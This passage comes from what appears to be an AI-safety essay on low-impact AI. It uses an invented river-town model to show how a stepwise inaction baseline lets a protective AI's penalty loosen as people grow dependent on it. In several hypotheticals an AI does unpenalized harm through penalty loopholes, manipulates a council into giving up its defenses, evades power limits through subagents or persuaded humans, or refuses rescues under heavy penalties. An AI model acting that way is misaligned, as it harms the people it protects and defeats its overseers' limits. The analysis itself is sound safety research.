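The town that sold its pumps could have used the money to strengthen a different defense. Park and colleagues examine this objection with a version of their model that has two skills. AI takes over one, and people put all the time they save into the other. Average capability ends up modestly higher than without AI, but only while the AI remains poor at the second skill. Once it is good at both, people's abilities in both decline. By the same logic, an AI that guards only against floods would leave people free to prepare for fires and epidemics, whereas one that guards against every catastrophe would leave them fewer defenses to improve.

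A defense can improve under protection, as happened with smallpox. While immunity in the population was disappearing, the means of restoring it got better. The United States spent two decades preparing for a smallpox attack although the disease no longer existed in nature. McQuiston and colleagues describe how, because of this preparation, reliable tests and a licensed vaccine were available from the start when mpox spread around the world in 2022. Unlike the old vaccine, the newer one was safe for people with weak immune systems.

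These means were mostly outside the African countries where mpox is endemic. The new vaccine was expensive, needed cold storage, and had seen little use there. The World Health Organization did not add it to the list that United Nations agencies rely on for purchases until September 2024, and the first doses reached the Democratic Republic of Congo around that time, after tens of thousands of suspected cases. Americans had kept up their defenses because their government went on paying for protection against a threat that seemed to be over, but the people who had lost the most from the end of vaccination had no such program.

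## How does this decline enlarge what the penalty permits?

Baseline drift loosens some versions of the impact penalty every year, even if designers never change its weight. Other versions penalize rescues so heavily that the AI stops rescuing anyone, and the designers then have to loosen the penalty themselves.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that a threat, such as the river in flood, would do 100 units of damage every year to a society without any defenses. When the AI starts work, people's own defenses can stop 90% of that. Under its protection, this share falls by a fifth each year. If the AI stopped working after t years, the damage in that year would be

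loss = 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8ᵗ).

| Year | Share that own defenses would stop | Loss that year if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 72% | 28 |
| 2 | 58% | 42.4 |
| 3 | 46% | 53.9 |
| 5 | 29% | 70.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 90.3 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real society. There is evidence that defenses can decay under protection, but none that they decay by a fifth a year.

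The AI stops the whole threat while it works, so nobody sees any damage in these years. The loss in the last column is hypothetical until the AI fails. This loss rises fastest at the beginning, and two thirds of the eventual increase has happened by year 5. A committee that first reviewed the AI's limits then would miss most of the change.

The stepwise inaction baseline includes all of this decline because it starts from the world as it is today. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, write that this baseline should allow for how others in the environment, such as humans, respond to the AI. This assumes that the world keeps adjusting to the AI's actions in ways that favor the right goal. In the model, however, people respond to the AI by selling their pumps.

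### When only losses count

Suppose that the penalty counts only losses, and that it adds up all damage in a single total. If the AI stops the threat but does h units of harm along the way, the deviation from the baseline is

d = max(h − loss if the AI stops, 0).

In year 0, the AI can do up to 10 units of harm without any penalty, because people would have lost 10 units anyway if it had done nothing. In year 5 it can do up to 70.5 units without penalty, and in year 10 up to 90.3, even though the penalty's weight and deviation measure haven't changed.

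An AI has no reason to do harm just because the harm is unpenalized, but it may have other reasons. Suppose it earns a reward of 20 for stopping the year's flood, and the penalty has a weight of 1. A quicker way to stop the flood earns 1 extra unit of reward but does 50 units of harm to the countryside. In year 0, that harm exceeds the unpenalized allowance by 40, so the AI takes the slower way. In year 2, the excess is down to 7.6, still far more than the extra reward. In year 3, the allowance reaches 53.9, so the harm is no longer penalized and the AI takes the quicker way, as it would even if the extra reward were only 0.01.

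The harm does not help the town, since the slower method would have saved it just as well. This is the least defensible way that drift loosens a limit.

The result depends partly on combining all losses into a single total. A measure that counted losses of homes and farmland separately would not let the AI ruin a field because it had saved a house. It would still let the AI damage anything the flood would have destroyed, just as the AI driver could spill coffee without a penalty. In year 0 that would be little, because the pumps would have saved most of the town, but by year 10 it would be nearly everything within the flood's reach.

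Most catastrophes are rarer than a yearly flood. Suppose the 100 units a year are an average, and the river does 1,000 units of damage once every ten years and none in between. In a quiet year, doing nothing leads to no damage, so the AI has no free allowance. When a flood is coming, the allowance is 100 units if people still have their original defenses and 903 units if they have gone ten years without using them. The AI therefore has the most freedom during an emergency, when people have the least time to watch what it does.

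### When every change counts

A penalty on every change would penalize the AI for the full 50 units in any year. Designers have another reason to prefer it, since a penalty on losses alone may not stop an AI from disabling its off switch. In five gridworld tests by Turner and colleagues, the version that penalized only losses had the best possible outcome in four but failed the one with the off switch. The version that penalized every change passed all five.

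The measure penalizes saving a town, because that is also a change. Suppose it scores protection and side effects separately and adds the two scores. (With a single net total, the AI would have a reason to do harm, because after stopping the flood in year 10 it could bring its penalty back to zero by doing 90.3 units of damage.) The reward for protecting the town is still 20 every year.

| Year | Penalty for protecting, at weight 1 | Net reward | Highest weight at which the AI still protects |
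|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 28 | −8 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 53.9 | −33.9 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 70.5 | −50.5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 90.3 | −70.3 | 0.22 |

Doing nothing earns no reward and has no penalty, so its net value is always zero. The AI's reason to do nothing gets stronger as people need it more. In year 0, protecting the town is better than doing nothing by 10 units. In year 1 it is worse by 8, so the AI stops protecting the town and people lose 28 units to the flood.

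Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a single low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. The AI refuses because the rescue would be an enormous impact. Since it refuses from the start, people at least have a chance to find another way. The protective AI in the model does its job well for a year, while the town gets rid of its alternatives, and then stops protecting the town.

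An AI that learns only from penalties also ends up idle, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the inaction trap. When the experimenters trained an AI with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, its success at the task fell to zero in every run. They recommend using the reward to motivate the AI and the penalty only to guide how it acts. The protective AI starts out that way, with a reward twice as large as its penalty, but the reward stays at 20 while the penalty grows more than ninefold.

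### A car on the highway

Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where doing nothing is as unsafe as it is on the winding road. A penalty on every change would count the small steering movements that keep the car on the road as a large impact.

But the car's designers would notice on the first test drive if it refused to steer. They could then choose a weight that suits the road, which will be about as dangerous next year as it is now. The protective AI would pass its tests, because in year 0 it protects the town by a comfortable margin under a penalty on every change and has only 10 units of free harm under a penalty on losses. The later problems come from outside the AI, from the council's budget and the retirement of the pump crew, so engineers who inspected the AI after it stopped would find it unchanged.

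Lindner and colleagues also describe a dilemma for designers when the AI works in a chaotic environment, where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Unless the penalty's weight is very small, the AI does nothing, but a weight that small may not prevent serious side effects. Designers of a protective AI can face the same dilemma in an orderly environment because people have come to depend on the AI.

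### Turning down the weight

When the AI stops protecting people, its designers will face great pressure to lower the weight. To keep it protecting people through year 10, they need a weight below 20/90.3, or about 0.22. Suppose they choose 0.2. The same weight applies to side effects, so each extra unit of reward can now justify up to 5 units of side effects, up from 1.

For example, suppose a faster way of working the gate earns the AI 3 extra units of reward and does 10 units of harm to farmland. The AI won't use it if the weight is above 0.3. In year 0, the designers can choose any weight between 0.3 and 2, and the AI will both protect the town and spare the fields. By year 3, the weight has to be between 0.3 and 0.37. From year 5 on, no weight achieves both.

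Armstrong and Levinstein call this kind of adjustment tuning the dial. Like Lindner and colleagues, they warn that a single step could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. This could happen in year 3 of the model. The designers halve the weight from 1 to 0.5, and the AI still does nothing. They halve it again, to 0.25, and the AI protects the town but also ruins the farmland.

Armstrong and Levinstein's more serious worry was that there might be no safe weight. Even news that the AI had acted could spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. In the model, a safe weight exists at first but disappears as people's own defenses decline. Designers who found a safe weight at the start might reasonably, but wrongly, expect to find another later.

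Turner and colleagues were more optimistic about tuning. After their experiments, they suggested that designers could seemingly lower the weight until the AI became effective, and so reduce the risk of deploying one that was not cautious enough. That is sensible in a gridworld, where a failed trial does no harm. If a protective AI is already in service, every setting that is too heavy lets a flood through, and by year 10 the flood does 90.3 units of damage. Designers would then probably rather make the weight too light than risk another failure.

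The designers might also make one large cut to the weight early on. With a weight of 0.2, a reward of 20 can outweigh a total impact of up to 100. Protecting the town in year 10 uses 90.3 of that, leaving 9.7 for the protection's side effects, about what the original weight left in year 0. But if the designers make the cut in year 1, protection uses only 28 and leaves 72 for side effects, so a weight that barely works in year 10 is much too light for the years before it.

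Turner and colleagues' formula would make this problem worse. It divides the penalty by the value the AI could still attain if it did nothing, so that the units of value don't affect the result. Suppose this value falls along with people's welfare, from 90 in year 0 to 9.7 in year 10. The penalty for protecting the town then rises 84-fold, from 10/90, or 0.11, to 90.3/9.7, or about 9.3. Without the division, it would rise ninefold. A penalty weight low enough to keep the AI working in year 10 would, in year 0, let it do about 42 units of damage for one unit of reward. The formula uses the value the AI could attain, not people's welfare, so these figures apply only if the two decline together.

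Automatic tuning doesn't solve the problem either. Overman and Bayati's method raises the weight after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one, but its guarantee assumes that the baseline action does no harm. If the baseline action in year 10 is to leave the gate open, raising the weight after an accident pushes the AI toward leaving it open, which is the worst thing it could do.

### Caps and rewards that grow with the job

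Designers could cap the AI's total impact instead of using a weighted penalty. The two approaches are closely related because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, a penalty's weight can be understood as enforcing an implied cap. Lowering the weight has much the same effect as raising the cap.

In year 0, protecting the town takes 10 units, so a cap of 15 would leave 5 for side effects. By year 10, the AI needs a cap of at least 90.3 to protect the town. Suppose the designers raise it to 95 to allow for floods. In a year when protection takes 90.3 units, less than 5 are left for anything else. But if the river stays low one year, protection takes nothing, and the AI could use all 95 units on anything that earns it a reward, because the cap limits only how much it changes.

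The designers could instead make the reward grow with the damage prevented, for example by giving the AI 2 units for every unit of damage it prevents. The reward is still 20 in year 0, but it rises to about 181 in year 10. At a weight of 1, the AI then always has a reason to protect the town, so nobody needs to lower the weight. However, if the only way to stop the flood also has side effects, the AI will now accept up to 10 units of them in year 0 and up to 90.3 in year 10, the same figures as for the penalty on losses alone. The AI would also receive more reward as people's own defenses got worse, which is a dangerous incentive.

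Unlike the losses-only penalty, this penalty increases with each unit of side effects, so the AI will choose a less harmful way to save the town if one earns the same reward. It accepts 90 units of harm only if the alternative is to let the flood through.

### When people do the weighing

Drift can also affect a limit that isn't set by a formula. Suppose a committee has to approve every new power the AI requests, and its members ask each time what would happen if the AI had to stop. In year 10, the answer is a loss of 90.3 units, and almost any request looks proportionate by comparison.

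Suppose the AI asks for cameras in every home along the river. People would lose 5 units a year in privacy, and the cameras would prevent 2 units of damage from burst pipes, which the gate can't stop. In year 0, the committee compares the 5 with a loss of 10 and probably says no. By year 10, the loss it uses for comparison has grown to 90.3, so it says yes. Yet the cameras would leave people 3 units worse off in either year. The committee should have compared the town with cameras to the town without them, with the gate working in both. The result of that comparison stays the same as the pumps disappear.

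Mistakes like this can add up. If the committee approves ten such requests because each looks small next to 90.3, people lose 50 units a year in exchange for 20 units of benefit. Armstrong and Levinstein mention a related gap in their own approach, since a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if no single one does.

The claim that real committees would reason this way is a guess. A committee with enough time and competent staff might well make the right comparison. But if the AI draws up the options, as in one of the cases Moon and Boudreaux describe, it might leave out running the gate without cameras.

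A larger permission can also be correct. Suppose closing the gate would save the town but flood farmland worth 40 units. In year 0 this would be foolish, because the pumps would limit the town's loss to 10 units, but by year 10 the town would lose 90.3 units with the gate open, so closing it would be sensible. Ignoring the higher stakes would mean sacrificing the town to punish the council for selling its pumps. The committee should let the AI close the gate and then investigate why the town still has no pumps.

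Lindner and colleagues suggest another way to involve people, in which the AI could treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designer for guidance, especially when the penalty conflicts with the reward for the task. This would be useful for unusual side effects, but when every change is penalized, protection itself sets off the signal. If the AI had to ask whenever its penalty exceeded 20, it could protect the town in year 0 without asking, but from year 1 on it would need approval to stop each flood. People who had to say yes each time or lose the town would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

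Even a formal standard can become more lenient when a new AI replaces an old one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* defines an AI's performance as detrimental only if people end up worse off than they would have been if nobody had deployed it. The comparison starts from the state of the world when the AI becomes available. For the AI that the town deploys in year 0, the threshold is a loss of 10 units a year, assuming the town would otherwise have kept up its own defenses. If the town retires this AI in year 10 and deploys a successor, the successor's threshold starts at 90.3 units a year, because the old AI is gone and the pumps have been sold.

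The paper measures how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from this baseline toward the value of a world unconnected to what people want. Suppose people in such a world would lose 200 units a year. If the first AI worked so badly that people lost 100, the outcome would be 47% of the way from the baseline to that world's value. Under the successor, the same loss would be only 9% of the way.

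### What the result depends on

The increase is largest where people were well protected to begin with. If their own defenses initially stop half the damage, the loss from doing nothing can at most double. If they stop 90%, it can grow tenfold, from 10% to 100% of the possible damage, and if they stop 99%, it can grow a hundredfold. A country that had excellent emergency services would therefore see a much greater relative change in the AI's limits than one that had hardly any.

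The loss also depends on how fast the decline is, though even a slow decline has a noticeable effect. If the share that people can stop falls by 5% a year instead of 20%, the loss in year 10 is 46.1, more than four times the starting loss of 10. At 2% a year, it is 26.5. If regular drills keep the share from falling below 60%, the loss can't exceed 40, and if people fully keep up their defenses, it stays at 10.

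The model also leaves out new building on the flood plain. If this raised the potential damage by 5% a year, the loss in year 10 would be 147 units. Even with the pumps in perfect order, the loss would rise from 10 units to 16 by then.

Threats can also fade. If the potential damage shrinks by 10% a year while people's own defenses decline as before, the loss from doing nothing peaks at 41.6 in year 5 and falls to 31.5 by year 10. The limit therefore loosens and then tightens, but after ten years it is still three times as loose as at the start. To prevent any increase in the loss in the first year, the potential damage would have to shrink by 64% that year. Once a threat disappears, doing nothing no longer leads to a loss that loosens the limit, unless the defenses people gave up also protected against something else, as the smallpox vaccine did against mpox.

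The size of the increase also depends on the length of the forecast. The model covers only the year in which the AI stops. Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts with and without the AI's action at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps and give the nearer ones more weight. A longer forecast allows time for people to rebuild. Suppose they could restore their original defenses after two years without the AI. Over five years, losses from doing nothing would then total 211 units if the AI stopped in year 10, compared with 50 if it stopped at the start. That is roughly a fourfold increase, compared with a ninefold increase in the one-year forecast. A forecast based on the false assumption that nobody would ever repair the pumps would therefore give the AI too much freedom.

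Finally, designers can set an absolute limit on the harm itself. A rule that the AI may never destroy more than 5 units of a normal harvest would allow the same harm every year, whatever the flood would have done to the town. The effect of a fixed limit on the difference from the do-nothing world changes over time. If the measure counts only losses, a cap of 5 on that difference allows 15 units of harm in year 0 and 95.3 in year 10. If it counts every change, a cap of 15 lets the AI protect the town in year 0 but forbids it in year 1. However, to limit the harm itself, someone has to decide beforehand that a ruined harvest counts as harm and a dry town does not, and designers had hoped an impact penalty would spare them from making such lists.

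## Does the penalty charge the AI for creating the dependence?

If a protective AI were penalized for every pump that a town sells because of it, the AI would have a reason to keep people from depending on it. Drift would still loosen the limit on its behavior, but at least the AI would have been penalized for the loosening. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the AI for part of the erosion at best, and often for none of it.

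### Is the flood the AI's doing?

Krakovna and colleagues argue for a do-nothing baseline on the premise that the AI does not cause the bad outcomes of doing nothing. Krakovna, writing on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), explained this premise in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* to a reader who felt that killing someone by doing nothing ought to count. Krakovna compared an AI that does nothing to one that nobody ever deployed, and reasoned that if someone dies while the AI is undeployed, the death is not the AI's responsibility or part of its impact.

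That is plausible for an AI that has never acted. In the numerical model, a town without the AI loses 10 units a year to the river, and nobody would blame an AI that had not been installed. The comparison also works fairly well for the initial inaction baseline, where the AI has been present but idle. The people who announced the AI encouraged the council to expect its help, and the council may have sold its pumps for that reason, but the AI did nothing to encourage this.

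The comparison fails for the stepwise baseline. By year 10 of the model, the AI has stopped ten floods, and people's own defenses have shrunk from 90% to 10% in response. If the AI now leaves the gate open, the town loses 90.3 units. It would have lost only 10 if the AI had never existed, so the other 80.3 result from the AI's work and people's reliance on it. The stepwise baseline treats the whole 90.3 as a loss the AI had no part in causing.

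The premise that the AI does not cause what happens when it does nothing is no longer true for most of the loss of 80.3. This doesn't yet make the AI responsible for that loss, since the council also had a part in it.

### The open door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues found a small version of the problem in their 2020 paper. An agent must open the door to leave for the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. Opening the door carries a penalty because an inaction rollout, which assumes that the agent does nothing afterward, predicts the broken vase. The penalty is therefore the same whether or not the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline and the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

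Vika's post adds a more alarming example. A self-driving agent accelerates along a straight road, then keeps a constant speed unless it acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted death when it accelerates. After that, the default is to run the light, so the agent receives no further penalty for hitting the pedestrian and would probably receive one for braking. Stuart Armstrong commented that the stepwise penalty is therefore inconsistent over time. The pedestrian's death counts as a large impact before the agent accelerates but doesn't count at all a moment later.

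The stepwise baseline has this fault because it removes every incentive for offsetting. That helps when an agent would otherwise put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of its task. The agent should not undo saving the vase, since that was the task, but an agent going to the store should close the door, because letting the wind in was not part of its errand. By this test, a protective AI should help to restore the town's pumps, because its task was to keep the town dry and not to leave it without working pumps, but the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to help.

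Vika suggests a compromise in which the baseline starts from the beginning of the task but restarts each time the agent receives a reward. If a protective AI received a reward every year, the baseline would restart every year, so the AI would have a reason to repair this year's erosion before the reward arrives, but no reason to repair last year's.

### Ten yearly charges

In the numerical model, the equivalent of opening the door is another year of protection. Suppose that a year without the AI would leave people's defenses where they were, because people would have to use them, while a year with the AI reduces them by a fifth. Suppose also that the penalty counts only losses, scores defenses separately from flood damage, and looks one year ahead. The AI's charge for year t is then the protection that people lose during that year:

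charge = 100 × 0.9 × (0.8ᵗ − 0.8ᵗ⁺¹) = 18 × 0.8ᵗ.

| Year | Loss that year if the AI stops | Charge for the year's erosion | Total charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 28 | 14.4 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 9.2 | 53.1 |
| 5 | 70.5 | 5.9 | 66.4 |
| 9 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 80.3 |

The ten charges add up to 80.3, exactly the protection that people have lost, but they do little to prevent the loss. The AI earns 20 a year for protecting the town, so at a weight of 1 it has a net gain even in year 0, when nobody depends on it yet and the charge is highest, at 18. The charge then falls every year because there are fewer defenses left to erode, and it is close to zero once everyone depends on the AI. A new AI that took over in year 5 would face a charge of 5.9 and no charge for the 60.5 units that people had already lost.

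The penalty also gives the AI no reason to help the town rebuild its defenses. Suppose that in year 5 the AI could help the town buy back all its pumps, so that the loss if the AI did nothing would fall from 70.5 units to 10. A penalty that counts only losses would ignore this improvement, and one that counts every change would penalize the AI 60.5 for it. The AI would already have been penalized 60.5 for the erosion in years 0 to 4, so its total penalty would be 121, even though the town would be exactly as well defended as at the start.

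The full charge also depends on scoring defenses separately. If the measure adds all damage into one total, the damage the AI prevents this year offsets the added damage from weaker defenses next year. In year 0, the town would lose 28 units over two years if the AI protected it once and then stopped, compared with 20 if the AI did nothing in both years, so the charge is 8. In year 1, the losses are 42.4 and 56. The benefit of the AI's help outweighs the erosion within the forecast, so the charge is zero from then on. A longer forecast would count the missing pumps in more years and make the charge larger.

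The assumption about a year without the AI matters even more. People rely on a protector because it is there, not because of what it did on a particular day. If the river floods only once every ten years, the AI leaves the gate alone in the other nine, just as it does in the baseline, so there is no action to penalize in those years. The council can still sell the pumps. The penalty is also zero if the council has already budgeted for the sale and would go ahead after a year without help.

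If instead a single missed flood would frighten the town into buying back all its pumps, then protecting the town in year 10 would prevent it from regaining them. The charge would be about 82 units, far more than the reward of 20, so the AI would let the flood through. The penalty would then favor rebuilding, but only through a disastrous flood.

### When people do the dismantling

So far, the penalty calculation has counted the sale of the pumps as an effect of the AI. But the council voted to sell them, so the penalty needs a rule for effects that depend on other people's decisions. The AI might sell the pumps itself, urge the council to sell them, publish forecasts that make them look unnecessary, or just close the gate so reliably that the council decides on its own that it doesn't need them. In all four cases, the town would still have its pumps if the AI had acted differently. Most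 people would hold the AI responsible in the first case but hesitate to do so in the last.

If designers penalize the AI for all four, the AI has a reason to control the council, perhaps by blocking the sale, withholding its safety record or steering the election. Researchers call this clinginess, meaning that the AI restrains other people's effects on the world as well as its own. Alexander Turner's post *Worrying about the Vase Whitelisting* proposed penalizing any kind of change missing from an approved list. A commenter called clinginess the proposal's most damning failure, arguing that a safeguard added to an AI with good values should not spoil those values, and that this one would make the AI try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe.

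The danger may be smaller than that, because taking over a council is itself a large change, and a penalty that also covers that change would discourage it. The AI might score better by influencing people less, for example by leaving the small floods to the pump crew. That would be a good outcome, but the AI would choose it only if it scored better than quietly manipulating the council.

Designers could avoid penalizing the AI for what people decide by simulating a world in which the AI does nothing but people react as if it had acted. Anything that people do in both the real and simulated worlds then counts as their own doing. The council would sell the pumps in both, so the AI would receive no penalty for the sale. It would also receive no penalty if it had persuaded or threatened the council into selling.

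This gives the AI a reason to get people to do things for it, and a protective AI in particular could gain by persuading them to give up their defenses. In the model, a penalty on losses alone lets the AI do 28 units of unpenalized harm in year 1. If the AI persuaded the council in year 0 to get rid of every defense at once, it could do 100 units of unpenalized harm in year 1. An AI that gains from shortcuts would therefore benefit from the town's helplessness without being penalized for causing it.

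A rule between these two would penalize the AI for manipulation but not for ordinary influence. To write it, designers would have to make a value judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable. A truthful report that the gate has never failed is probably acceptable, even though it might lead more people to sell their pumps than any threat would.

### Whose abilities does the penalty track?

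Even if designers settled this, the penalty might leave out most of the town's loss, because relative reachability and attainable utility preservation track the AI's own options. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical.

Suppose the measure tests 1,000 possible goals and scores each as 1 if the AI can achieve it and 0 if it can't. "Keep the town dry" scores 1 both before and after the pumps are sold, because the AI can close the gate. Only goals that require the pumps drop to 0. If there are two of these, and the AI never needed to achieve either, the average falls by just 0.002 even though the town has lost nearly all its ability to protect itself.

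Turner acknowledged the general point in the discussion below Vika's post, writing that if an agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, they will never show up in its calculation of what it can attain. This did not trouble Turner much, because the measure was mainly meant to stop advanced AI from seeking power, and preventing side effects seemed hopeless unless that could be done.

Such a measure might still detect dependence through the AI's gain in power. A town without pumps has to do what the AI wants, because the AI could leave the gate open. The AI can therefore achieve many goals that it couldn't before. Attainable utility preservation counts gains in the AI's abilities as well as losses, so it could penalize the AI for acquiring this hold over the town. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalize it.

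However, Naiff and Goel describe how an agent can get around limits on its own power by creating a second agent that the limits do not cover, or by convincing a human to act for it. The stepwise baseline also weakens the penalty, because power that the AI gained in earlier years is already part of the world in which it does nothing today. Measuring what *people* can do would address the loss more directly.

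### Taking away the safety net

Philosophers have long debated whether someone who withdraws help does harm or merely allows it. Many believe doing harm is harder to justify, so the answer affects what the helper may do. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) examines cases in which a person removes a protection that is keeping someone else alive.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard compares rival theories using a pair of cases in which someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter has put a net below. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets the jumper die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan holds that withdrawing protection merely allows harm if the person withdrawing it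 also provided it, and it either needs their continuing effort or is not yet working.

The AI's flood protection seems to pass this test. The AI provides it and has to act each time the river rises, so an AI that stops would only be allowing the flood. (The case is less clear if the gate belongs to the town, because the AI is then withholding something that isn't its own.) But McMahan's 1993 account also required that the helper be "not causally responsible for the person's need for aid or protection", as quoted by Persson and Savulescu in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005). The town needs protection in year 0 because of the river, but by year 10 it needs far more because it got used to having the AI.

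McMahan later treated the condition as unnecessary. Suppose you infect someone with a deadly disease, keep them alive by connecting them to your own body, and then disconnect yourself. On his view, disconnecting is still letting die, but your earlier act of infecting them then becomes a killing. By analogy, the AI's fault would lie in making the town dependent over the years, not in stopping. A stepwise penalty covers only the present moment.

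Persson and Savulescu reject McMahan's analysis. They think that anyone who removes working life support causes the death, whoever provided the support, though they also think this can be permissible. One of their examples is closer to the town than the burning building is. A dying patient's body adapts so fully to a drug that withdrawing it causes a fatal kind of shock before the disease can kill. They call this a killing because the withdrawal creates a new cause of death. In year 10, the town's damage has both kinds of cause. The river was always going to do 10 units of damage, as the disease was always going to kill the patient, and the other 80.3 units come from the town's adaptation to the AI's protection.

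Frances Kamm has a different test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Letting someone die can be easier to justify because the victim loses only what the helper was providing at that time, and people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of the helper's current efforts. In year 0, the town can stop 90% of the damage on its own, but in year 10 it can stop only 10%. So Kamm's test seems to drift in the same way as the stepwise baseline, because the longer the AI has helped, the less the town has that counts as its own.

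If the AI did wrong by making people dependent, it matters how strong its duty to repair the damage is. Jason Hanna discusses a related case in which you poisoned a teapot this morning, and someone will drink from it this afternoon unless you warn them. Hanna thinks you must give the warning even if you could save five strangers from drowning instead, although you should normally save the larger number. But you may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. On this view, the duty to stop your own past act from doing harm is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue but weaker than the duty not to do harm, so the AI would owe the town more than a passing stranger would. The cases are not quite parallel, because the poisoner meant to kill and the AI meant to help.

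People are allowed to stop helping partly because they have lives of their own. Kamm points out that reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences. For example, being tired of operating a flood gate would not do much to excuse an AI that stopped and let a flood happen.

### When a lighthouse goes dark

Courts have had to decide what a protector owes to people who rely on it. In October 1951, a tug ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, and seawater did about $62,700 of damage to the cargo on its barge. The companies involved blamed the Coast Guard, alleging that the island's lighthouse had gone dark because of a loose connection, that nobody had checked the light since September 7, and that nobody had warned ships that it was out.

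In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government could be liable for harm caused by the Coast Guard's negligence in running a lighthouse. The Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse. But once it had chosen to do so and led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take due care to keep the light working, to notice if it failed, and to repair it or warn people. The majority called it basic tort law that anyone who undertakes to warn the public of a danger, and so induces reliance, must do it carefully.

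A do-nothing baseline would have missed the harm, because a lighthouse that has gone dark gives off as much light as no lighthouse. The difference is in what the captain expects. Without a lighthouse on the chart, a captain might have kept farther out, but one who expects a light may take darkness to mean open water. The stepwise baseline leaves out this difference, which the law counts.

In the river town, the rule would require the operators of a protective AI to maintain it carefully and to warn people if it failed. It would not require them to stop the town from selling its pumps or to replace the ones it sold. The Supreme Court allowed a warning as an alternative to repair, which works for a captain who can steer by other means. A town without pumps needs a much earlier warning, because a notice on the day of the flood is nearly useless if replacing the pumps takes two years.

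The four dissenting justices noted that navigators had been warned that the light was "unwatched", meaning that nobody tended it. They disagreed with the majority mainly about how far Congress had allowed people to sue the government, but the warning also raises the question of whether it was reasonable to rely on the light. If the AI's designers tell the council every year that the AI might fail, and the council sells the pumps anyway, the town has a weaker case.

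### Harm compared with what?

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for an AI to calculate it. One approach compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

U measures how well things go for the person affected. The formula takes an expected value because nobody can be certain what the default would have led to. It has the same form as a penalty on losses alone, and the user has to supply the default.

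Suppose the AI leaves the gate open in year 10. Its harm to the town depends on the default:

| Default | Town's loss under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves the gate open | 90.3 | 0 |
| The AI closes the gate | 0 | 90.3 |
| Nobody ever deployed the AI | 10 | 80.3 |

Leaving the gate open is a sensible default for a passing stranger, who has no duty to the town, but closing it is a better default for an AI that has promised to do so. The third default isolates the dependence. The formula works equally well with all three, so it gives designers no basis for choosing among them. The stepwise inaction baseline in effect uses the first, so it treats the AI as a passing stranger every time the river rises.

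The formula also lets its user leave out effects that reach the victim along particular causal paths. In the third row, the user could leave out any effect that passes through the council's decisions. The comparison would then be with a town that never had the AI but sold its pumps anyway, and the harm would fall from 80.3 to zero. In deciding whether to leave that path out, the user faces the same choice that designers faced with clinginess.

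Another kind of definition replaces the default action with a default level of well-being, and counts outcomes below that level as harmful. This avoids the need to imagine a world without the AI. But somebody still has to set the level, and if they reset it each year to what the town could manage alone, it will drift too.

### Should the council own the result?

One can also argue that the council should bear the responsibility. It knew what the pumps were for, had the authority to keep them and spent the money from the sale. Treating its decision as an effect of the AI ignores the council's own choice. It might also make the problem worse, since a council that expects someone else to be blamed for the flood has less reason to pay for pumps.

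Some philosophical work supports this. Woollard discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who regularly refuels an elderly neighbor's furnace. One day he has no time because he is rushing to save some friends, and the neighbor dies of cold. Quinn says that the man allowed the death but did not kill the neighbor, so a habit of helping doesn't turn stopping into killing. Woollard also argues that removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. The pumps did belong to the town, but the town itself removed them.

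Still, the neighbor in Quinn's example was presumably frail before the help began, whereas the town could once look after itself. The people who made the decision may not be the ones who suffer for it. By year 10, some councilors have retired, and the flooded houses contain children and tenants who never had a say. The council's choice is also less clearly its own if the AI drew up the options. In a larger society, there may be no council to hold responsible, because thousands of hospitals, utilities and households each cut a little for good reasons.

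These objections weaken the argument but don't defeat it. A council that had honest warnings and sold its pumps anyway bears much of the blame, but that doesn't settle what the AI's penalty should be. A homeowner who leaves the front door unlocked may be partly to blame if a burglar gets in, but the house-sitter still may not break the furniture because a burglar would have taken it anyway. Likewise, even if the council is entirely to blame for the missing pumps, that is no reason to let the AI do another 80.3 units of harm without a penalty.

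## Should the baseline be fixed to a world without the AI?

Designers could withhold those 80.3 units by comparing the AI's effects with a world in which the town never had an AI. In that world the council kept its pumps, and the river does 10 units of damage a year. The AI's free allowance is then 10 units in both year 0 and year 10, whereas the stepwise inaction baseline would give it 90.3 in year 10.

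### The argument

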